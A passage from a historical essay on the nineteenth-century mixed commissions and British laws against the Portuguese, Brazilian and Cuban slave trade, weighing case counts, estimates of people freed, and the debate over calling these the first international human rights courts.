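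The House of Lords rejected Palmerston's first bill. Some peers objected that it made Parliament take sides in a diplomatic quarrel that belonged to the Crown. The Lords then asked the Crown to order the captures itself, and he brought in a second bill that left the quarrel out of its preamble. Under this arrangement, the Crown gave the navy its orders, while Parliament protected the officers from lawsuits and gave British courts power to try the ships.

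The Duke of Wellington opposed this version too. In the debate printed in Hansard's *Suppression of the Slave Trade*, he warned that British officers would have to board French and Spanish ships to find out whether they were Portuguese, which would breach Britain's treaties with France and Spain. He thought threatening war would be more honest, and expected Portugal to then give way "by return of post". He and seven other peers signed a protest that called the captures acts of war against a country with which Britain was at peace. The Earl of Minto, who ran the Admiralty, replied that officers already had to board ships to check their flags. His reply partly answered the point about French ships, but it did not explain why a British court could try Portuguese ones.

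The bill became law on 24 August 1839. Under the UK Parliament's *An Act for the Suppression of the Slave Trade*, often called the Palmerston Act, British admiralty courts could condemn Portuguese slave ships seized on either side of the equator as if they belonged to British subjects, and suspicious equipment was enough evidence. The courts could also condemn any slave ship whose owner or master failed to prove its right to fly some nation's flag. Palmerston expected traders to throw away their papers once no flag was safe, and he wanted the courts to be ready for that.

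Portugal called the Act "a gross usurpation of power", but it did not go to war. The joint courts at Freetown lost much of their work. They heard roughly sixty cases in 1839. They judged 29 ships in 1840, according to Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1840*, and the number was down to eleven by 1842. At least some of this work had moved to other courts. The *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1841* mentions ships taken to vice-admiralty courts at Freetown, St Helena and the Cape, and expresses doubt that the total number of captures had changed much since 1840. One of the eleven cases of 1842 shows how convenient the new route was. Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1842* records that the captor could not prove the ship was Spanish, so he withdrew the case in order to prosecute it in a vice-admiralty court.

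The Act also let Britain avoid the joint court at Rio. In 1841 Ouseley, a British diplomat there, had the *Dois de Fevereiro*, a ship under Portuguese colours, sent to the British colony of Demerara in South America. He complained that fraud and bribery were delaying cases at Rio and corrupting the treatment of freed captives. Palmerston approved and ordered the navy to send other ships under the Portuguese flag to British colonies for trial. This kept captives out of forced apprenticeships in Brazil, but British planters also wanted their labour. Brito cites an estimate that the scheme may have taken more than 10,000 Brazil-bound Africans to the British West Indies.

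Lord Aberdeen, who became Foreign Secretary in 1841, was more conciliatory than Palmerston and reopened the talks with Portugal. The two governments signed a new treaty at Lisbon on 3 July 1842, which included the equipment clause that Portugal had long resisted. In return, Britain stopped trying Portuguese ships in its own courts. UK Parliament's *5° & 6° Victoriae, cap. CXIV* stopped the Palmerston Act from applying to Portuguese ships seized in the Atlantic from 1 December 1842, although the earlier Act still covered ships without a flag.

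The treaty created four new mixed commissions, which opened in 1844. According to pdavis.nl, two sat in British colonies, at Cape Town and Spanish Town in Jamaica, and two in Portuguese ones, at Luanda in Angola and Boa Vista in the Cape Verde Islands. The new rules also provided for filling empty seats, which had given Britain an advantage at Freetown. According to the text in The Gazette, if a Portuguese judge on British territory died or left, the Portuguese arbitrator took his place, and after him the Portuguese consul and vice-consul. Portuguese commissioners also joined the colonial governor on the boards that supervised freed captives in British colonies.

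Portugal now began to enforce its own ban. Its warships seized more slavers off Africa, and its prize courts condemned ships caught in coastal waters, where the mixed commissions had no power. In 1847 the British commissioners at Luanda reported that a Portuguese prosecutor had appealed to Lisbon against an acquittal, which they took as proof that the authorities there were sincere. Naval witnesses told Parliament in 1848 that Portugal had been making a serious effort for several years, though they disagreed about how well it was working.

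Slavers became less willing to fly the Portuguese flag, and the new courts never had many cases. Martinez concludes that the British-Portuguese courts "were killed by their own success". The courts did help to deter slavers from using that flag, but many slavers were soon sailing under Brazilian colours or without papers, and the trade to Brazil was growing. The small number of Portuguese cases therefore did not mean that fewer captives were crossing the Atlantic.

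Britain's use of force worked against Portugal partly because Portugal could end it by signing a treaty. A treaty would give Portuguese shipowners a Portuguese judge again and spare their government from having Portuguese ships tried in British courts.

### Brazil: the piracy clause

Aberdeen hoped to repeat this with Brazil. He considered offering Brazil a treaty like the Portuguese one of 1842 and, if it refused, treating it as Britain had treated Portugal. Brazil preferred to let the old arrangement lapse. On 12 March 1845 it told Britain that the right of search and the mixed commissions would end the next day, fifteen years after its ban on the trade. It allowed the courts six months to finish their pending cases.

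One article of the 1826 convention had no expiry date. It provided that slave trading by Brazilian subjects would be "deemed and treated as piracy". Lopes Gama, a member of Brazil's Council of State, had warned his colleagues about this article before the deadline. He wanted a new agreement first, because otherwise Britain would keep the piracy article without the rules that had limited its navy.

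In May 1845 the British government's lawyers advised that the article still allowed Britain to seize Brazilian slave ships on the high seas and punish their crews as pirates. Aberdeen put the argument to the Lords in July. According to Hansard, he admitted that the article could not make slave trading piracy under the law of nations. But he maintained that Brazil had made the trade illegal by a compact with Britain, and that Britain could therefore enforce the compact against Brazilian subjects.

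Two MPs attacked this reading in the debate printed in Hansard's *Slave Trade Brazils*. Milner Gibson pointed out that no Brazilian law made the trade piracy, so Britain would be punishing foreigners for something their own country did not treat as piracy. William Hutt thought the article naturally meant that Brazil would punish its own subjects, and that if Brazil failed to pass the necessary law, Britain could treat the failure as a cause for war. Sir Robert Peel, the Prime Minister, answered that Hutt's reading would make the article useless to Britain. He added that the bill would let British courts deal only with ships and goods, and that they would not try Brazilians as criminals.

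Peel's best evidence came from the Brazilian government. In November 1829 it had told merchants that ships leaving Africa by 13 March 1830 could finish their voyages without "the liability of being treated as pirates", and that Britain was instructing its naval commanders to ensure this. The notice suggests that Brazilian officials expected British warships to act against later voyages. But British warships then had a treaty right to search Brazilian ships, and the joint courts could try them, so the notice does not show that Brazil had agreed to trials before British judges alone.

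Brazil made a stronger argument from the convention itself. If the piracy article already gave Britain the power to search, capture and try Brazilian ships, the two governments would not have needed the other articles, which granted those same powers with careful limits. British lawyers had advised in 1835 that offenders under the piracy article should go before the ordinary criminal court at Rio. Brazil seems to have had the better case. Its government declared that it would not recognise the consequences of the new law "except as the effect and result of power and violence".

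British judges were also wary of treating slave trading as piracy. In 1845 a British warship captured the *Felicidade*, a Brazilian schooner equipped for slaving but carrying no captives. Its crew killed the British sailors on board and retook the ship. An English court sentenced them to death, but the appeal judges overturned the convictions because the British had no legal right to hold the ship.

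The Aberdeen Act, reproduced on pdavis.nl, became law on 8 August 1845. It removed the section of the 1827 statute that had reserved these cases for the mixed commissions and let British admiralty courts try ships seized after 13 March. As in 1839, Parliament protected naval officers from lawsuits.

Many of the ships went to St Helena, a British island in the South Atlantic where a vice-admiralty court had operated since 1840. In the first half of 1848 that court heard 33 cases, three times as many as the Freetown joint courts had heard in all of 1842. Nineteen of the ships were Brazilian and the other fourteen had no papers. pdavis.nl's *Vice-Admiralty Court report on seized 'Josefa'* describes one group of cases in which the judge condemned two Brazilian brigs and ordered them broken up. The captors had already destroyed two other ships as unseaworthy and brought only parts of them to the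 island. The judge held that those two had no right to any flag. More than 25,000 Africans landed at St Helena in the mid-nineteenth century, according to a library summary of Pearson's *Distant freedom*.

Even so, the Brazilian trade grew in the late 1840s. Britain had removed its tariffs on Brazilian sugar, which increased the demand for enslaved workers. Some MPs wanted to give up the whole policy. In April 1849 the Commons debated a motion against the Aberdeen Act. According to Hansard, the MP who moved it complained that Britain was suppressing the trade "by means not sanctioned by international law".

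### Brazil's law of 1850

In 1850 a few British warships began attacking slave ships in Brazil's territorial waters and harbours. One warship exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort. Aberdeen had claimed only a right to seize ships on the high seas, so these attacks went beyond Britain's own legal argument.

Brazil could not risk a war with Britain. In September 1850 it passed a new law against the trade and this time enforced it on shore, where traders landed and sold the captives. Arrivals fell from more than 30,000 in 1850 to about 5,000 in 1851, and by 1853 there were none. In 1855 the *Mary E. Smith*, a schooner that traders had fitted out illegally in Boston, sailed for Brazil with about 400 captives. The crew could find nowhere to land them and began to run out of food and water. A Brazilian warship captured the schooner, and the authorities punished members of its crew.

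The timing suggests that the naval attacks pushed the Brazilian government to act when it did. The trade had grown through five years of captures at sea, and Brazil had largely stopped enforcing its 1831 law after the first few years, so neither captures nor a law had been enough. Brazilian opinion had also been turning against the trade before 1850, which must have made the new law easier to enforce. It is hard to say how long Brazil would have taken to end the trade without the British warships.

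The joint courts had no part in ending the Brazilian slave trade, and Brazil did not ask for them back. In 1845 Peel had hoped that Brazil would follow Portugal and sign a new treaty. Twenty years later the Aberdeen Act was still in force, although the trade had stopped. Lord Brougham, a veteran abolitionist, reminded the Lords that Aberdeen had promised to repeal the Act once the trade ended. According to Hansard, he said the Act had deeply offended Brazilians and held back those who wanted to free the slaves.

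### Cuba and the American courts that had no cases

Cuba was now the slavers' main market, and the trade there rose and fell with Spanish policy and the price of sugar. It declined in the 1840s after a captain general began enforcing the ban and Spain passed a stricter criminal law in 1845. In January 1847 the British commissioners at Havana reported that no slave ships were arriving or leaving. But in the mid-1850s sugar prices rose, officials relaxed enforcement and the trade recovered.

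Fear of American annexation kept British warships out of Cuban harbours, and the United States still refused to let Britain search ships under its flag.

The American Civil War changed that. President Lincoln's government wanted to keep Britain from siding with the Confederacy, and it also thought the slave trade was wrong. In March 1862 the Secretary of State, William Seward, agreed to a treaty with a right of search, on condition that the proposal appear to come from the United States, so the two sides produced a false exchange of letters. They signed the treaty on 7 April, and the Senate approved it unanimously later that month.

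The *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* allowed searches within 200 miles of the African coast, south of the thirty-second parallel north, and within thirty leagues (about ninety miles) of Cuba. It created three joint courts, at Freetown, Cape Town and New York, and no one could appeal against their judgments. The negotiators had learned from the older treaties, so they included the full list of suspicious equipment from the start, required condemned ships to be broken up, and arranged for crews to go home for trial with the witnesses and evidence against them. Ships seized off Cuba were to go to New York, far from the merchants and officials of Havana.

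The judges took up their posts and drew their salaries, but they never heard a case. Martinez thinks this was largely because slavers stopped using the American flag once it no longer protected them. The Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870* attributes it instead to the dwindling of the trade and to the end of slavery in the United States, which made large-scale smuggling into the country very unlikely. But by then the slavers were supplying Cuba, so the loss of the American market cannot by itself explain the lack of cases. A third possible explanation is that Spain stopped the trade at its destination.

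Suppose that *N* slave ships sail in a year, that a share *a* of them use the American flag, and that the navies catch a share *q* of those. The courts can then expect this many cases:

expected cases = *N* × *a* × *q*

The courts will have no cases if any one of the three numbers is close to zero. Deterrence would mainly lower *a*, while Spanish enforcement would lower *N*. Either could leave a court empty, so the lack of cases alone is not enough to tell which one happened.

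The Cuban trade took a few years to die out after 1862, so slavers were still at sea when the courts opened. None of them came to trial as an American ship, which lends some support to Martinez's view that traders had abandoned the American flag. In earlier decades they would have switched to another flag, but by 1862 they had no good alternative, because the Spanish and Portuguese treaties had equipment clauses and British courts could condemn ships with no flag. The American treaty probably deterred slavers as much as it did because Britain had already closed these other routes.

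That still does not prove that the treaty ended the trade to Cuba. The trade declined in the 1840s and recovered in the 1850s without an American treaty, so Spanish enforcement and sugar prices could greatly change its volume on their own. In the 1860s Spain enforced its laws more strictly, sugar prices fell, and buyers had begun to doubt that slavery would last. Martinez gives all of these a significant part in the final suppression. The war may also have contributed, since the defeat of slavery in the United States gave Cuban planters another reason to doubt its future. The treaty probably explains the courts' lack of cases better than it explains the end of the Cuban trade.

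### The last courts close

The older courts had been short of work for years. The courts at Spanish Town and Boa Vista closed in 1851. At Freetown, according to figures cited by Brito, the mixed commissions heard only seven cases of non-Brazilian ships after 1845. Britain and the United States abolished their three courts in 1870, before the treaty's first ten-year term had run out. In July 1871 Britain and Portugal signed a convention adding to their 1842 treaty, and the commissions at Freetown closed the same year.

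## The record: cases, people freed and effect on the trade

By the time they closed, the joint courts had condemned more than 550 ships and declared nearly 80,000 people free. Martinez calculated the ship figures below from a database of slave voyages. Her figures for people freed come from the Freetown registers and Bethell's earlier research.

| Court | Ships condemned | Ships released | Share condemned | People freed |
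|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freetown | 484 | 29 | 94% | about 65,000 |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 87% | about 10,000 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 64% | about 3,000 |
| Luanda | 5 | 6 | 45% | no total |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | 100% | no total |

The Freetown row combines the separate courts that sat there. Freetown heard more than four-fifths of the cases, so its high condemnation rate largely determines the overall average of 91 per cent.

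The lower rate at Rio does not by itself show that the Brazilian judges were protecting slavers. They disagreed with their British colleagues about ships seized with no captives aboard, and Martinez thinks they probably had the better legal argument, because Brazil had never accepted an equipment clause. The Luanda court deserves more suspicion because its Portuguese judges in 1844 and 1845 were notorious participants in the slave trade.

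The draw for arbitrator still mattered in the courts' last cases. According to Bethell's notes to *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, the last ship tried at Freetown was the Spanish *America*, which the court condemned in 1864 on the British arbitrator's deciding vote. The last ship heard by any joint court was the Portuguese *Dahomey*, captured at the mouth of the Congo in 1866. A Portuguese arbitrator decided the case at Luanda, and the court acquitted the ship.

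### Why the totals disagree

Bethell counted 50 cases at Havana and 44 at Rio, while Martinez's figures add up to 55 and 39. Bethell worked from the annual reports that the British commissioners sent to London, and Martinez used the database's entry for how each voyage ended. A voyage has only one such entry, so a ship like the *Maria da Gloria*, which went before the courts at both Rio and Freetown, can count for only one of them. This could explain some of the five cases missing from Martinez's Rio count, but not the five extra ones at Havana. Both pairs of numbers add up to 94, so the two counts may have assigned a few of the same ships to different courts, though the matching totals may be a coincidence.

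In their *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1845*, the Freetown commissioners counted 501 condemnations and 27 cases that ended in withdrawal, dismissal or restoration. Their total of 528 is 15 more than the database has for Freetown over the courts' whole existence, but the condemnation rate is almost the same, at 95 per cent.

By the end of 1845 the Freetown courts had emancipated 64,625 people, but officials had registered only 56,935 of them in the colony. The commissioners gave no reason for the difference of 7,690.

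The gap already stood at 7,660 at the end of 1841, according to the totals in the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1841*. Over the next four years the courts emancipated another 4,788 people and officials registered all but 30 of them, so whatever caused the gap had almost stopped by 1842. Some of the missing people may have died between judgment and registration, and the word "here" suggests that others may have landed somewhere else. Early clerks may also have kept poor records. The totals cannot show how much each cause contributed.

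The gap between the number of people emancipated and the number registered affects the usual estimate of how many people the courts freed. Martinez's figure of about 65,000 for Freetown matches the number emancipated. Counting only registered people at Freetown lowers the total for Freetown, Havana and Rio from about 78,000 to about 70,000.

### What the courts did for the people they freed

A judgment of condemnation gave captives a legal claim to freedom and usually spared them the plantations of Cuba or Brazil. After reading the registers, Martinez concludes that the courts made these people's lives "at least a little bit better", and that cautious wording is about right. The historian Jake Subryan Richards, whose book *The Bonds of Freedom* is the subject of an LSE article, describes how the authorities forced people they had "liberated" from slave ships into bonded labour.

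Freed people's prospects depended heavily on where the court sat. About five in six of the people in these totals were freed at Freetown, in a colony without plantation slavery. The other 13,000 were freed at Havana and Rio, where most people who looked like them were slaves. Employers in Cuba could hold emancipados for decades or sell them under another name, as the emancipados' later histories show.

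The totals also leave out everyone who died between capture and judgment. Dysentery, fever, smallpox and eye diseases were common on slave ships, and a British prize crew could do little about them on the way to court, as The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* explains. According to the commissioners' report for 1845, the navy that year brought to the vice-admiralty court at Freetown four slave ships that had carried 2,829 captives when seized. Only 2,032 survived to be emancipated, so more than a quarter had died. These were not joint court cases, but captives on their way to a joint court faced the same dangers.

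### How much of the trade reached the courts

Martinez finds that between 1830 and 1845 an average of 18.8 per cent of each year's known slave voyages ended up in the joint courts. The share was highest, at 39 per cent, for voyages that began in 1835.

These percentages cover only known voyages, as recorded in the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database, which SlaveVoyages publishes. When Martinez used it, the database contained nearly 35,000 voyages, or more than 80 per cent of the estimated total over four centuries. Its compilers drew on court records, among other sources, so a slaver that came before a court was likely to be included because the court kept a file with its name, route and captain. A slaver that landed its captives secretly on a Cuban beach might have left no record. The missing voyages are therefore mostly ones that escaped the courts, which makes the courts' share look larger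 than it was.

It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that the database contains every voyage that ended in a joint court, and a fraction *C* of all voyages. If *s* is the courts' share of the voyages in the database, then:

true share = *C* × *s*

With *C* at 80 per cent, the average for 1830 to 1845 falls from 18.8 to about 15 per cent, or roughly one ship in seven. The figure for 1835 falls from 39 to about 31 per cent. This correction may be too large, because the records are more complete for later years. It may also be too small, because voyages from Brazil are especially likely to be missing. Either way, a substantial minority of the ships came before the courts in the courts' busiest years.

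The courts' share of the captives was much smaller than their share of the ships. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) gives an average of 525,000 people shipped across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. At that rate, slavers would have shipped about 1.4 million people between 1819 and 1845. The joint courts freed about 78,000, or between 5 and 6 per cent. The share of ships is higher partly because it covers only the courts' busiest years, and partly because many of the condemned ships carried no captives, including 20 of the 22 that the Freetown courts tried in 1841.

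Other historians have estimated the share of slave ships the navy caught, whichever court tried them. Martinez cites David Eltis, who calculated that joint or national courts condemned about one ship in five, and Christopher Lloyd, who put captures at one in four. Bethell wrote that the navy's squadron never took more than "a small proportion" of the ships that crossed to Cuba and Brazil each year. He thought even that number remarkable, because until 1840 the squadron never had more than eight ships to patrol the whole West African coast.

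Capturing one slave ship in five was not enough to make the trade unprofitable. On figures that Macleay, the British judge at Havana, took from a slaver's invoice, an investor who lost no ships would have made an average profit of twice his outlay. Losing one in five would have reduced that to 1.4 times his outlay, a cut of 30 per cent. This might have driven out investors who had little capital or were unwilling to take risks, but others still had good reason to continue.

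### The estimate of 90,000 people spared

The number of people the courts freed leaves out anyone who was never put on a slave ship because the navy had caught it first. To estimate how many there were, Martinez multiplies the 225 ships that the joint courts condemned with no captives aboard by 400, the average number of captives on a slaver between 1830 and 1850, and gets 90,000. She warns that it would take a much more elaborate analysis to tell how many of these people would have been put on the captured ships, or how many left on other ships instead.

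That second uncertainty is serious. A slave trader who had collected 400 captives on the coast did not let them go because a cruiser had seized the ship he was expecting. He held them until another ship arrived, or sold them to someone else. If *r* is the share of these captives who were eventually shipped anyway, then:

people spared the crossing = 90,000 × (1 − *r*)

If other ships took half of the 90,000 people the captured ships could have carried, the captures spared 45,000 people the crossing. If other ships took nine in ten, the captures spared 9,000. Nobody has a reliable value for *r*, the share other ships took, so 90,000 is better read as the capacity of the captured ships than as an estimate of people saved.

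Evidence from the coast suggests that *r* varied a great deal. At Ambriz, a port in what is now Angola, traders had reportedly shipped about 1,000 captives a month. According to the commissioners' report for 1841, the cruisers were so active that only one cargo, of 127 people, got out between October 1840 and the following April. At the old rate, several thousand would have left in that time. Yet the commissioners thought that slavers had shipped more people from the coast as a whole in 1841 than in 1840.

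Palmerston gave Parliament a much larger estimate. He thought that ships captured empty over ten years could have carried around 190,000 people. He included ships condemned by British vice-admiralty courts, and at 400 people each his figure implies about 475 ships. Slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade, so the captures could have saved all 190,000 only if the trade would otherwise have been more than a third larger. That is possible, because demand in Brazil was strong, but the objection about replacement ships also applies to his figure.

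### Prices, insurance and the witnesses of 1848 to 1850

Martinez, citing data compiled by Eltis, reports that the price of slaves rose significantly during the years of suppression. Naval captures could have raised prices by reducing the supply, but growing demand from sugar and coffee planters would also have raised them, so the increase alone is not enough to separate the two causes. A better test would compare prices on both sides of the Atlantic. Higher demand in Cuba or Brazil should have raised prices in Africa too, while captures should have widened the gap between what a captive cost in Africa and what a planter paid.

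Insurance is more direct evidence that traders feared capture. Witnesses told Parliament that heavier patrols had sometimes driven up premiums or made cover impossible to buy. Some underwriters also wrote policies that excluded ships seized under the treaties, which left the ship's owner to bear the loss. They would hardly have excluded a risk they thought trivial. The exclusions do not show how many voyages the risk prevented.

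In the late 1840s, Parliament set up committees in both Houses to decide whether the effort to suppress the slave trade was worth continuing. William Smith, one of the two commissioners who had reluctantly sent back the *Maria da Gloria*, told the Commons committee that suppression was "a failure". He did not think any system was likely to succeed, because "the demand for slaves will always create a supply". But Smith had left Freetown by about the time Spain accepted the equipment clause, so he had not seen the system at its strongest.

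Commodore Charles Hotham, who had commanded the West African squadron from 1846 to 1849, was equally gloomy. He suggested a new treaty with Brazil that would allow the trade for a fixed period. Critics thought him an ineffective commander, and his own testimony partly supported them. Asked what knowledge of Africa he had before taking command, he answered, "None whatever." Once there, he had not consulted any of the officers under him.

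Other witnesses thought the patrols had worked. Captain Butterfield, of the West African squadron, said Portuguese merchants had told him he was catching at least three-fifths of the slavers that tried to sail from his part of the coast. He had also boarded a lawful merchant ship that was taking slave traders and their families back to Rio because they had given up the business. Captain Christopher Wyvill said the slave trade on the east coast of Africa fell dramatically between 1844 and 1846, and he credited British cruisers, the new treaty with Portugal and an agreement with local chiefs. David Turnbull, who had criticised the courts severely, still believed the treaties had reduced the trade to Cuba.

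Butterfield and Wyvill had taken part in the operations they praised. They may have been right about what they saw, but each knew only one stretch of coast for a few years, and if a trader gave up there, another could have replaced him elsewhere. Palmerston told the Commons committee that without suppression the trade as a whole would have "increased in a vast proportion", as planters used cheap slaves to open up huge areas of Brazil. This is plausible, and it would explain how the patrols could have had an effect even while the number of captives was rising. But he had no way to measure how large the trade would have become.

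Witnesses also disagreed about whether suppression had made the crossing crueller by leading traders to pack captives more tightly. Joseph Denman said it had, and Palmerston said it had not.

In March 1850 the Commons voted 232 to 154 against withdrawing the patrols and abandoning the treaties. The vote settled the policy, but it is weak evidence that the policy was working, because many members may have voted on principle.

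### Patrols or falling demand?

In *The Long Campaign* (*Explorations in Economic History*, 2025), the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan try to separate the effect of the navy's anti-slavery patrols from changes in demand. They use new archival data to trace how the patrols grew and how much they reduced the trade. They also study how members of Parliament voted on proposals to end the patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises their results.

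They found that the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but were at best modestly successful in reducing the trade. The large fall came after Brazil passed its law against the trade in 1850. By mid-century, nearly 80 per cent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, so closing the Brazilian market mattered more than catching ships on their way to it. Members voted for the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle, so the 1850 vote is better evidence of their convictions than of the navy's results.

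The results on the trade fit the steep fall in arrivals in Brazil after 1850, but they do not show that British naval power was unimportant. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade, but they include the pressure that led Brazil and Spain to enforce their own bans. Gwee and Tan also found that the Aberdeen Act helped to bring about Brazil's law by letting the navy seize Brazilian ships. In both accounts, the trade ended when governments closed their ports to it, and Britain helped to push them into doing so.

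Historians still argue about how much credit Britain deserves for Brazil's decision. *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850* (Needell, 2002) reviews the dispute. Bethell argued in 1970 that British pressure ended the Brazilian trade, while later historians pointed to slaveholders' fears of revolt and of yellow fever. These causes could have worked together, since a government facing British warships could more easily persuade slaveholders who had begun to fear the trade.

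In the best-known estimate, Kaufmann and Pape put the cost of the campaign at 1.78 per cent of Britain's national income in an average year between 1808 and 1867. The diplomatic, legal and naval costs of suppression, which would include the joint courts, came to only 0.05 per cent. Most of the rest was business that Britain lost by giving up its own slave trade and slave colonies, such as the trade in slaves itself (0.55 per cent) and exports to the West Indies (0.54 per cent). Britain would have borne much of this loss even if it had never stopped a foreign ship.

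About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly from disease in the West African squadron. According to Marginal Revolution, Gwee and Tan found that the patrols occupied just over 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak, around 1850. Martinez puts the share higher for the 1840s, at between a sixth and a quarter of the navy's ships.

### What a joint court added to a capture

Most of the evidence on prices, insurance and shipments concerns the navy, which did not always need a joint court. By Gwee and Tan's totals, the joint courts condemned a little over a third of the ships the patrols captured but freed about half the people. Vice-admiralty courts dealt with most of the others. These proportions are rough because they compare counts from different sources, but they clearly show that British courts could condemn slave ships in large numbers without a foreign judge.

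The joint courts were also more restrictive. They released ships that the navy had caught on the wrong side of the equator or under the wrong flag, even when everyone agreed the ships were slavers. Purely British courts would have served Britain better if the only aim had been to condemn as many slavers as possible.

After the ruling in *Le Louis*, Britain needed its partners' consent to search their ships in peacetime. They gave it in treaties that also gave them a share in the judgments. Britain later seized Portuguese and Brazilian ships without consent, but doing this in the 1820s would have meant acting against Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands and Brazil, any of which might have treated the seizures as acts of war. The joint courts let the captures go on for twenty years without that risk. By the end of 1841, the Freetown courts had heard more than four-fifths of the cases they would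 ever hear.

The navy depended on having a court that could try its captures, as events in 1845 showed. After the treaty with Brazil ended and before the Aberdeen Act passed, British cruisers kept seizing Brazilian slavers for a time. They brought four to Freetown, where no court had the power to try them. One was unseaworthy and had to be broken up, and two reportedly went home to Brazil. The fourth, the *Princeza*, set out on another slaving voyage before the navy caught it again.

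The cruisers then almost stopped making such captures. They took only one ship with Brazilian papers between 23 July and 22 October, and they later gave it up. The commissioners blamed the gap in legal authority before officers could act under the new law. There was no shortage of slavers, since the squadron seized or destroyed 75, counting all flags, on the west coast between January and early December.

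Captures resumed once the Act took effect, and before the end of the year the vice-admiralty court at Freetown had five Brazilian ships to try under it. Officers needed a court that could condemn the ships they captured, but it did not need to have a Brazilian judge.

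## Whether these were the first international human rights courts

Martinez, a law professor at Stanford, argued in 2008 that the mixed commissions, which legal scholars had almost forgotten, were the first international human rights courts. Standard histories trace permanent international courts to the Permanent Court of Arbitration of 1899 and the Permanent Court of International Justice of 1921, and usually trace international human rights law to the Nuremberg trials. In her view, both histories should begin with the treaties of 1817.

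She points out that the courts were permanent, drew their judges from different countries, applied international law and had an openly humanitarian aim. They also freed nearly 80,000 people. By comparison, the International Court of Justice had heard only 136 cases in sixty years, and she thinks most of them had little tangible effect.

Martinez also looks for connections with the twentieth-century human rights movement. W. E. B. Du Bois, who had written his doctoral dissertation on the suppression of the slave trade, attended the founding conference of the United Nations in 1945 for the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. The non-governmental delegates there helped to get human rights into the UN Charter. She also finds a modern argument in the British parliamentary hearings of 1848, where a questioner asked Palmerston whether a country that had abolished the death penalty could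 legitimately press other countries to do the same. Palmerston said it could, just as England had pressed them over the slave trade.

### How well the grounds hold up

The courts were certainly permanent, unlike the claims commissions before them, and they began eighty years before the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

The treaties also gave each government a judge, although at Freetown the British judges often sat alone.

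The law was international too, but narrow. Each court applied a treaty between two states, and the general law of nations still allowed the slave trade. A judge could therefore condemn a ship for breaking its own country's treaty with Britain, but not on the ground that enslaving people was wrong.

The humanitarian aim is harder to assess. The European powers at Vienna had called the trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality", and British abolitionists clearly believed this. But the treaties with Spain and Portugal were also meant to protect lawful slave traders.

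The number of people freed shows what the courts achieved, but not whether they were human rights courts, because a court can free people for reasons that have nothing to do with their rights.

### Ancestors or lookalikes

In 2013 the human rights scholar Philip Alston reviewed Martinez's book on the subject in the *Harvard Law Review*. Martinez sets out Alston's objections and replies to them in *Human Rights and History*.

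Alston doubted that the abolitionists relied much on the idea of rights. A search of a 400-page collection of pamphlets from the 1780s and 1790s had found the word "rights" 28 times and "human rights" not once. Martinez answered that historians had long established that Enlightenment ideas of rights were important to the movement, and that President Jefferson had used the phrase "human rights" in 1806 when he asked Congress to ban the trade. She is probably right about the movement. But the pamphlets and Jefferson's message are evidence of how campaigners and politicians talked, whereas the judges at Freetown worked from a treaty that did not mention any rights of the captives.

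They also disagreed about the phrase "crime against humanity". Some nineteenth-century lawyers applied it to the slave trade, and Martinez sees in their usage two ideas that still define such crimes, namely that they deny their victims' humanity and that they concern the whole world. Alston thought the connection weak, because international law has consistently refused to treat historic slavery as a crime against humanity in today's sense. The lawyers' arguments resemble modern ones, but in the courts' busiest years Britain never persuaded other states to make slave trading an international crime, so the courts had no such crime to apply.

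The historian Samuel Moyn goes much further than Alston. He dates the human rights movement to the 1970s and argues that earlier versions resemble it but differ in meaning. He compares them to the older writers who, as Jorge Luis Borges observed, seem to resemble Kafka only because we have read Kafka. For Moyn, human rights require a mass movement across borders and norms that stand above the state.

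Martinez replies that much of modern human rights law would fail this test, because states write and ratify the treaties and have to carry out the judgments of courts such as the European Court of Human Rights. She also points to people and methods that passed from one campaign to the next. Many early campaigners for women's suffrage had learned to organise in the antislavery movement. In 1840 the World Anti-Slavery Convention voted to expand the mixed courts' jurisdiction, so at least some activists saw the courts as a tool they could improve. She compares the idea of human rights to a remix, which needs older material.

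This answers Moyn well about the movement, but less well about the courts. If the mixed commissions had been a model for later courts, someone designing those courts should have mentioned them, but Martinez cites nobody who did and admits that she cannot explain why lawyers forgot them. Alston himself accepts that talk of rights developed with a strong element of continuity. It is much less certain that the mixed commissions influenced later courts, and the historians Seymour Drescher and Paul Finkelman call them "harbingers rather than originators".

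### Captives in a case about property

Emily Haslam quotes that verdict in *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*. She argues that because captives were freed only if their ship had been lawfully captured, the courts never recognised that they had a right to freedom.

The treaties' rules on compensation treated the captives as property. If the navy had captured a Portuguese ship unlawfully and the owner had lost his captives, the court was to value them at the price they would have fetched at the end of the voyage, minus the charges due on a sale and an allowance for the usual number of deaths on the rest of the crossing. The captives received no compensation, even when the court freed them. Those who settled in Sierra Leone were not certain whether they were British subjects until Parliament decided the question in 1853.

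Haslam adds that better policing would not have removed the problem. If the navy had made only lawful captures, every captive might have gone free, but the law would still have treated them as property whose fate depended on how a naval officer had behaved.

A defender of Martinez could reply that modern courts have jurisdictional limits too. A human rights court may turn away a person whose rights a government has plainly violated if that government never accepted its authority, and the victims of the Nazis were not parties to the case at Nuremberg. So the captives' lack of a voice in the proceedings cannot settle the matter by itself. But a court that turns a victim away leaves him where he was, whereas in the *Maria da Gloria* case the Freetown judges ordered the captives back to the slaver, although they knew the voyage was illegal. They were deciding who was entitled to the captives,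 and under the treaty it was the owner.

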